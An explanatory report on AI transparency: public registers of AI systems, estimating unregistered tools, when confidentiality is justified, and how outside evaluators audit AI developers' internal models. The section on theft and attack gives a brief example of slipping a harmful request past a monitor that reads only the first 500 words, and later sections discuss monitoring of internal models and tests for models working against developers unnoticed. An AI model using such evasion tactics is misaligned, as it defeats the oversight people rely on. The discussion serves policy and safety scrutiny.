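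In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. The lack of evidence carries little weight, since a department that doesn't look for violations will rarely see evidence of them. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to find out why so few people complain, or to set up a way to look for violations that nobody has reported.

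It is unclear how much the department could do if it tried. Wright and colleagues write that the law doesn't empower it to start its own investigations or demand documents. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement. Both may be partly right. An official can read a company's website without any special power, but would need the power to demand records to establish whether a company that has posted no notice has a covered tool.

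*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different rules that other states have since written. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to notify employees when they use AI for certain purposes, such as hiring or discipline. Wright and colleagues had recommended tying the duty to a tool's purpose because it removes the argument about weights. But as of June 2026, Illinois had postponed its detailed rules, so employers still don't know exactly what to put in the notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires a notice with the tool's trade name and the sources of its data. A trade name would give an applicant something to investigate. But the duty applies only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so Connecticut will have much the same argument as New York.

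New York City also has trouble listing the tools its own agencies use. A local law requires an annual report on them, and the March 2026 edition documented a record number. In a follow-up audit, the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). This gap is harder to excuse than one among private employers, because the city can more easily order its own agencies to answer. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to analyse the tools and take complaints from the public. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

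### Registers in Europe, America and China

National registers vary so much in what they cover that their sizes can't be meaningfully compared. The counts below come from different years, and several registers have grown since.

| Register | Who must make entries | What the public can read | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | Developers, and deployers in the public sector | Most entries, but not those on policing, migration and border control | Not yet open |
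| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | Published records | 33 in January 2025 |
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies, mostly without a legal duty | Published entries | Several hundred in 2024 |
| US federal AI inventory | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Most entries | More than 1,700 uses in 2024 |
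| China's algorithm filing | Companies whose online services could sway public opinion or mobilise people | A short summary of each filing | 30 on the first list, in August 2022 |

Only the EU and Chinese registers cover private companies to any great extent, and China's covers services that the public uses online. A company in China that ranked its own staff with a private tool would generally not have to register it. The British, Dutch and American registers would cover a tool like the benefits agency's but not one like the warehouse company's.

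The best check on whether registers are complete comes from the Netherlands, where the Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations in 2024 which AI systems they were using or testing. They named 433, of which only about 5 percent were in the public register. Some were experiments or minor office tools that did not have to be registered, so the gap does not measure how often organisations broke the rules. Still, a citizen reading the register would have missed hundreds of systems that the organisations knew about. The true total may be higher, because the court relied on what the organisations reported.

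In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Britain's register contained only 33 records when a parliamentary committee criticised it in March 2025, although more than a third of the 87 public bodies in an earlier National Audit Office survey had said they were already using AI. As in the Netherlands, not every use of AI needs a record, but British departments had been slow to add records even after the government made the standard mandatory for them in 2024.

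The EU's database will cover more systems. Developers will register their high-risk systems, including any for which they claim the exemption for minor tasks. Public authorities will also register the systems they use, but private deployers need not, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. The disability charity could therefore look up the benefits agency and find its tool. A rejected applicant could find the vendor's ranking product but not learn whether the warehouse company had bought it.

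Entries on high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Osborne Clarke's marked-up law shows that these entries will also contain less information. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, go into national registers instead. For everything else, the European Commission's *Article 71* requires data that the public can search easily and a computer can read. Data in that form would have saved Gerchick's team much of their work.

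Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reports that the European Commission will not open the EU's database of high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027. The amendments of July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems but did not change the separate article on registration, so companies may technically have had to register from 2 August 2026 in a database that was not yet available.

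The database may also miss many older tools because the Act exempts systems that predate December 2027. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites critics who said companies might rush products to market before the deadline. Whether or not they do, a missing entry in 2028 won't mean that an employer has no such tool or that its tool is harmless.

### Estimating how many systems are missing

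An auditor with a second list of systems can estimate how many a register has missed by checking what share of that list the register includes. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

In an invented city, the public register lists 60 AI systems. The finance department's purchasing records show 50, and 15 systems appear in both. The register therefore contains 15 of the 50 purchased systems, or 30 percent. If it contains 30 percent of all the city's systems too, there must be 60 / 0.3 = 200 in total. The calculation is usually written as

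60 × 50 / 15 = 200.

The two lists together name 95 different systems (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 of the estimated 200 would be on neither. Because only 15 systems appear on both lists, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 130 to 260.

The method assumes that a system on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, the same systems are often missing from both lists. Suppose the city has the 200 systems that the method estimated, plus 100 chatbots and writing tools that staff use without telling anyone. These tools are free, so they are not in the purchasing records, and nobody registered them. The lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 200, but the true number would be 300. The estimate is also too low if large, well-known systems tend to be on both lists and small ones on neither, because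 the overlap is then bigger than it would be by chance, and a bigger overlap makes the estimate smaller.

Other errors push the estimate up. The auditor might miss a match because the register lists a product under its trade name while the invoice names only the reseller. If this happened with five systems, the correct overlap would be 20 and the estimate would fall to 150. The estimate would also be too high if agencies mostly registered software they had written themselves, because those systems never appear in purchasing records.

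A random inspection avoids the assumption about the two lists. The auditor picks some of the city's offices at random, talks to the staff, looks at their computers and records every AI system in use. If the inspectors find 40 systems and only 8 are in the register, the registration rate is 20 percent, and the city, with 60 registered systems, probably has about 60 / 0.2 = 300 in total. This works only if the inspectors find nearly everything and the offices they visit are typical, and it costs far more than comparing two spreadsheets. But it can find the free chatbots that comparing spreadsheets would miss.

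New York could not simply apply either method to private employers, because it has no access to their purchasing records or computers. Vendors' customer lists would be a good substitute, but, as Wright and colleagues point out, the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. A state or national government would probably have to require the lists.

### Making omissions harder

Fines alone have done little. New York's could reach half a million dollars a year, but the city has rarely taken enforcement action, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they wrote. Employers deciding whether to publish consider the chance of a fine as well as its size, so doubling the maximum would change little while that chance stays close to zero.

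The evidence for inspection is stronger. By reading the same 32 sets of documents more closely, the Comptroller's staff found many more potential problems than the city did. But this tested how well they read published audits, not whether they could find secret tools. The Dutch survey comes closer to testing that, because auditors asked every organisation directly and learned of hundreds of systems missing from the register.

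A legislature could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it scores or ranks applicants with software, even if the answer is no. An employer that filed nothing would clearly be in breach, and one that wrongly answered "no" would have made a false statement. Some employers that Wright's students looked at had already volunteered on their websites that they did not use such tools. The declaration would take employers that use no such tools a few minutes a year. It would work best with a question about what the software does, since a question about how much it "substantially assists" would reopen the argument over how much weight its output carries.

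Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, with a fixed format and old versions kept. This would stop employers that publish audits from quietly replacing a bad result and make it much easier to compare the audits with other lists, but it would not expose an employer that declares nothing. If each entry included the product's version number, an auditor could also tell whether a change in the results followed a change in the software.

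Another approach is to make registration a condition of doing business. Under the AI Act, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database may not use it and must inform the supplier. A supplier that doesn't register therefore risks losing a sale, which is a more immediate worry than a fine. A government could go further and forbid its finance departments to pay invoices for AI systems that have no register number.

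Nobody has yet tested such a payment rule on AI, but the EU's trading rules are an encouraging precedent. The number of company identification codes worldwide roughly doubled during 2017, to almost a million, as companies prepared for the ban on trading without one. Investment firms only had to check whether a client had a code, whereas a finance clerk would have to recognise that an invoice for "case management software" covers an AI system. The vendor may also have added the AI in an update long after the agency signed the contract, so agencies could require vendors to report new AI features before switching them on. A payment rule would still not cover software that an agency writes itself or the free chatbots that its staff use, and the government would need inspections to find those.

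## When is confidentiality justified?

An organisation may leave a tool out of a register to avoid scrutiny, but it may also have a good reason to keep part of that tool private. For example, a bank's fraud software would catch fewer thieves if they could read its rules. Whether confidentiality is justified depends largely on what the organisation wants to withhold and from whom. A good reason for hiding a model's code may not justify hiding its error rate.

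### Trade secrets and investment

Suppose a company spends two years and £20 million finding, buying and cleaning data to train a model. If a competitor can find out which data mattered, it can buy the same data and skip the search. Companies then have less reason to pay for such searches, and customers may end up with fewer good models.

Elon Musk's xAI made a similar argument when it sued to block AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. The argument may be stronger for older systems. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*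 points out that developers of those systems invested before the law existed and could more reasonably have expected confidentiality.

In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. He found that xAI relied on "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it would have to reveal any trade secret, according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, explains that companies do not have to publish model weights or source code. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI, have released their summaries, LawAI reports. They evidently thought a summary would not do them serious harm, although each also decided how much detail to include. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal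 judges appeared sceptical at a hearing on 18 November.

Companies also lose secrets when staff leave. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to take confidential information, including source code. In June 2026, a judge dismissed the suit for the second time, because asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). A company that can't rely on the courts to protect a secret has more reason to guard it. But companies that hire each other's researchers probably already know a good deal about each other, so they may learn less from a published summary than its author fears.

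### Theft and attack

If a company announced that its monitoring software checks only the first 500 words of an AI agent's instructions, an attacker would put the harmful request after word 500. Knowing where a company stores its model weights and who can reach them would help a thief even more. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that unreleased models are especially tempting targets, because a country that steals one catches up at once instead of waiting months for the release. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models.

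Neither incident began with a company publishing too much about safety. Hiding a safeguard also hides its faults from people who would report them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies gave them non-public versions. The companies then used the results to strengthen the safeguards.

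These examples support showing safeguards to a few experts, not to everyone. They come from companies that agreed to the tests, so they are weak evidence about safeguards elsewhere.

### Other people's records

To check whether the benefits agency's tool makes mistakes, an auditor needs thousands of claimants' files, including their diagnoses and perhaps their bank details. Removing the names may not be enough to hide claimants' identities, because a 43-year-old man with a rare disease could be easy to recognise in a small town.

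Privacy is therefore a strong reason to keep individual files from the public, but it can't justify refusing to show a claimant her own file. It is a weak reason to withhold totals, such as the number of refusals that the agency later reversed, unless a group is so small that the total identifies someone. The question is difficult when a person cannot check her own result without seeing other people's, as happened in both court cases described below.

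### Gaming a known rule

If a tax office announces that it inspects every return claiming more than £1,000 in expenses, it will soon receive many returns claiming just under £1,000. Some of the people filing them will have cheated, and the inspections will no longer catch them.

Good evidence of this comes from Colombia, where the government gave households a poverty score and offered benefits to those below a cut-off. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover found that an implausible number of households began scoring just below the cut-off around the time local officials obtained the formula. The effect was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians or their staff were altering scores to win votes. Keeping the formula from the public would not have stopped them, but an outside check of the scores might have.

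The easier it is to fake what a rule measures, the more the rule needs to be kept confidential. An applicant can add a keyword to her CV in seconds, but she can't quickly invent five years of paid bills. If she starts paying her bills on time to improve her credit score, the lender gets the behavior it wanted. An agency can also publish the factors it considers while keeping the exact thresholds private, and check some cases at random so that nobody can be sure of avoiding inspection.

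### National security

An army might have software that recognises tanks by the heat of their engines. If the enemy finds out, it will cover the engines, and soldiers who rely on the software may die before anyone notices that it has stopped working. AI Frontiers warns that if a civilian American company built a model that could automate research and China stole it, China might use its larger energy supply and willingness to build to overtake the United States.

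This is a strong reason to keep details from foreign governments, but it doesn't apply to a country's own inspectors. AI Frontiers itself calls for the US government to require more information from companies about their internal models, and notes that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens face oversight even though they sell nothing to the public. Outsiders can seldom judge a national security claim because the facts that would support it are also secret, so someone with a security clearance has to test it. Otherwise, an army could claim national security to hide even routine software, such as a program that schedules barracks repairs.

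### Races between developers

News of progress inside one AI company may lead others to rush. If a developer reported that it had moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, competitors might do the same and spend less time on safety.

Secrecy can also speed up a race, because competitors who can't see each other's progress may assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed it had far fewer than feared, but by then the United States was already building more of its own. This is one example from a different technology, and neither effect seems to have been measured well among AI companies.

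Charnock and colleagues argue that the risk of a race is minimal because disclosure to regulators and other outsiders also improves oversight. Better oversight might make a race less dangerous, but it would not by itself stop a competitor from speeding up.

### What AI developers could disclose

California and New York require reports on internal models but define their contents vaguely. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions to make these reports more specific. The questions cover any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. They sort the questions into four categories and consider what could go wrong if a developer answered them.

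| Category | Sample disclosures | Main risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few public tests; share of computing they use | Competitors learn about strategy or a coming model, and may speed up | A short delay; rounded figures; private reports |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Competitors copy valuable methods; the public criticises weak supervision | A public list of broad uses, with details for trusted outsiders |
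| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring; results of tests for misbehaviour | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to get around the safeguards | A redacted public account, with details sent through secure channels |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | Embarrassment; companies avoid looking for faults, or point to competitors with weaker rules | Public summaries and confidential reviews |

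Embarrassment is not a good reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that a summary can protect a company's public reputation but can't stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate, and such findings are a large part of why anyone would want the report. A more serious risk is that a company that must publish every problem it finds has a reason to run fewer tests. Sending the results privately to a regulator would weaken that incentive, and requiring certain tests would weaken it further.

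For developers unwilling to answer everything, the paper picks out four questions to start with:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it use?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

It proposes a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly.

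The remedies come from established practice in fields such as financial auditing, but a private report may still be wrong, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify one. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use developers' published safety frameworks as evidence against them. But regulators can do this only if they learn the truth, which for internal models often depends on a leak or an accident.

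### The share of computing given to internal models

One of the paper's sample questions is what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to models doing privileged work. The company would report an average for the past month. Suppose the share rises from 20 percent in March to 60 percent in June. The company may have automated much of its research, and a regulator would want to know this before the next model appears.

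Privacy is no reason to hide this figure, since it doesn't describe any individual. The figure wouldn't help a thief find the model weights either, though a sudden jump might suggest that there was something new to steal. The commercial objection is stronger, because the same jump could alert competitors to a new model months before its release. They might then speed up their own research, so the risk of a race is another reason for confidentiality. A foreign government could also infer from the jump that a new model was coming.

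All of these objections are to competitors or foreign states seeing an exact and recent figure. The company could give the regulator the exact figure every month and publish a rounded one six months later. Charnock and colleagues suggest much the same for figures like this, with public summaries, and private reports where a summary would reveal too much or might encourage a race. With this delay, academics and journalists would learn of the June jump only in December, too late to question the company about it at the time. A company that already advertises its internal progress, as OpenAI has done, also has a weaker case for delay.

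The figure could also mislead the regulator. The paper would let companies measure computing in several ways, including by *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the internal models handle 30 percent of the tokens but need ten times as much computing per token, they use 300 units of computing for every 70 used by the other models, or 81 percent of the total. The company could truthfully report either 30 or 81 percent. A regulator should therefore choose the unit and also ask for the total, because if the total doubles while the share stays the same, internal use has doubled too. An auditor would need the usage records to check both the share and the total.

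### How courts weigh trade secrets

In a credit dispute from Austria, the EU's highest court had to decide who should judge a claim of trade secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the firm claimed trade secrecy and said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

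An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already said enough. CK went to another court, which noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had shown her indicated very good credit and did not fit with the refusal. The court's expert said she needed her own data, the formula and the value the company had assigned to each factor. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated in the same way over about a year, which would mostly have been other people's.

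In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Such an explanation would help an honest applicant a great deal while revealing very little to competitors.

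If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must show the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was involved, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

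The ruling covers only automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a company that can show real human involvement may avoid it. The legal process is also slow. The ruling came more than five years after CK's victory in 2019 and sent her case back to Vienna.

An American court dealt with a similar conflict differently. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not reveal its algorithms even to the district, which did not check the scores. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. It also would not promptly correct a mistake in one score,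 because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's result. A teacher therefore could not be sure her score was right without the data behind all the others.

The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. He allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He wrote that if an agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms that people cannot properly challenge, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The two sides settled later that year.

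Under the European approach, a judge or regulator examines the secret and decides what the person may know. In Houston the vendor could keep its secret, but the district risked losing the right to dismiss people based on it. This gives public bodies a good reason to buy tools that others can check. The Houston ruling would not have helped teachers at a private school, because the constitutional right to a fair procedure binds only the government. Smith also rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, so teachers might win the right to check the arithmetic but not to have a better test. He noted that Wisconsin's highest court had allowed a judge to consider a secret risk score in sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence, so a human's involvement can protect a secret tool in America too.

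American law also limits what governments can make companies publish. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that requiring them to publish predictions about climate risk was probably unconstitutional (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026)). If courts treat AI the same way, a state would take less legal risk by requiring a company to publish a measured error rate than a forecast of catastrophe.

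### Who should know what

The table below is a suggested starting point for systems that affect people's rights or could cause serious harm. Lower-risk tools, such as one that sorts an office's email, need much less.

| | The public | Affected people | Regulators | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, in the notice of the decision | Yes | Yes |
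| Measured performance | Error rates and a summary of the tests | The same, plus their own data and what would have changed the result | Full results | Full results and the cases behind them, without names where possible |
| Safeguards | A general description | How to challenge a result or reach a person | Details, including failures | Details, and permission to test them |
| Code or weights | No | Usually no | When an investigation needs them | When a test needs them |

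Security, investment and national security are strong reasons to keep code and weights from the public, and most affected people don't need them, just as CK did not need a formula. The case for keeping safeguards confidential is more mixed. A description of how the company trains a model to behave well rarely helps an attacker, but the exact settings of a monitoring system might. The reasons for withholding measured performance are mostly weak, because a competitor can't use an error rate to build the tool and an applicant can't use it to fool the tool. The main exception is a result that shows attackers where a system fails, such as a list of the weapons that an airport scanner misses.

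None of these reasons justifies withholding everything from regulators, but they do justify rules about how regulators and auditors store what they receive. A regulator that held several companies' model weights would be a target for theft.

### Can the existence of a system be a secret?

Most reasons for confidentiality barely justify hiding that a system exists. EU law protects a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret, and the benefits agency gains no commercial advantage from hiding its tool from claimants. A dishonest claimant can't work out what to write just from knowing that software assesses the claim. A developer may have a good commercial or security reason not to announce a new model on the day its staff start using it, but that reason no longer applies once the model is released, and it doesn't justify withholding the information from a regulator that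 can keep it private.

Covert policing is a harder case, because telling a suspected trafficker that detectives are using software to search his intercepted messages would end the investigation. But the police can keep his case secret and still admit that they own the software. Wiretaps in the United States work roughly like this. The courts publish yearly figures, and the people named in a wiretap order must normally receive notice within 90 days of its end, although a judge can postpone this.

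The GDPR takes a similar approach to exceptions from its own rules, although it does not govern police investigations. A law that restricts people's right to information must be necessary and proportionate, and must include safeguards against abuse. It must also let people know about the restriction, "unless that may be prejudicial to the purpose of the restriction". An organisation can therefore sometimes withhold information without telling the person, but only if a public law allows it.

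The case for secrecy is much weaker once the police have arrested someone, because the suspect then knows about the investigation. The police in Coral Springs kept face recognition out of their files, although criminals could already read about the technique in newspapers.

The best argument for hiding a system completely comes from defence. During the Second World War, Britain could not admit that it was reading messages from Germany's Enigma cipher machines, because Germany would have changed its ciphers. An AI system that could find submarines by a method everyone thought impossible might need the same secrecy. Its government could still tell a few legislators or inspectors with security clearance, and set a date for reviewing the secrecy. Few military systems need this much protection, and most armies could admit that they use AI to select targets without revealing how.

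The laws described here mostly exempt defence as a whole, whether or not a particular system needs to be secret. California's training-data law does not apply to systems built for defence and available only to the federal government. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so they will not appear even in the closed section of its register. A country that wanted an independent check on such systems would need a separate, secret list that inspectors with clearance could read.

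## Can a confidential system be checked without being made public?

An inspector can examine a confidential system and publish only the conclusions. Governments have supervised banks largely in this way for more than a century, and in 2026 two leading AI developers began bringing in small outside teams to examine their systems. Nobody else can repeat such an inspection, so readers have to judge it by what the inspectors saw and who controlled what they wrote.

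### What each level of access can establish

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send a system questions and read its answers. The disability charity could write 500 invented claims, submit each one twice to the benefits agency's tool, changing only the claimant's age, and count how often the recommendations differed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because the answers come from the system rather than from a description of it. The method also works on any kind of model.

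*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to send a system requests and read its answers. An auditor with only that access can't see how the system handles requests they didn't send. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 10,000. An auditor who sends 1,000 random requests has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. And if the tool refuses older claimants more often, the charity can't tell from the answers alone whether the cause is the training data or the vendor's instructions to the model.

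*White-box access* adds the model's weights and the calculations behind each answer. An auditor can use those calculations to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further to find out whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box access* for everything around the model, such as training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results and conversations with staff.

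| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system answers the questions the auditor tried | Why it gave those answers, or how it handles other inputs |
| Internal workings | Whether a fault or hidden ability appears under much harder testing | How staff use the system, or that no fault remains |
| Documents and staff | What the developer knew and decided | Whether the records are complete |

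Real audits often fall between these levels. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. However, METR could use the model only through OpenAI's servers. An auditor may also get documents without the model. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR studied records and interviewed researchers for an assessment of Anthropic that autumn but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

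Evaluators need enough time with a system as much as they need deep access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited time, information and access to the model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one result. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

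Even generous access leaves some doubt about how far a result applies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from tests about how a system behaves outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

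### METR's pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.

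METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. METR assessed whole companies over a fixed month and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a company could not avoid examination by keeping a model unreleased.

METR did not need the companies' approval to release the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication, told them this was only a notice, and made minor edits after they commented. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

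At the top of the report, METR states that the companies made no *redactions* (passages removed before publication) that were important to its conclusions, other than those noted in the text. Readers can therefore see roughly the evidence that persuaded METR. But METR also says that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note, and METR itself decided what counted as important.

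The companies could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before approving the use of their information. All four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether another company joined and withdrew. METR offered this option because its work depends on good relations with developers. It says the same concern affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Few auditors are this open about the pressure on them, but the pressure still makes the report's favorable findings about the companies weaker evidence than its unfavorable ones.

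### The dispute over embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to non-public systems and documents. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in showed why a short visit may not be enough. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers also had more material than they could read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

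In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Later that month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document included independent evaluation but did not say how it should work.

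Two people familiar with the private negotiations, however, told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Watching the evaluators would protect secrets but might discourage staff from speaking freely, and barring them from working at two developers at once would make it harder for them to compare companies.

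Reuters saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, but they cause more problems in a safety audit because the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, may be the ones needed to explain a risk.

Anthropic replied that the claim about editorial control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters based its account of the negotiations on anonymous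 sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

### What the companies agreed to

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

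Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, started in the lowest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. A new evaluator therefore needs Anthropic's approval to publish criticism of the company until Anthropic decides to move it up a tier.

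To limit leaks, the agreement bars METR's embedded team from sharing its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR already had strict confidentiality rules of its own. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, and they refer to it by codenames.

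OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could work against their developers unnoticed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, but may not publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which is closer to consulting than auditing.

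Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how detailed these bargains have become. OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

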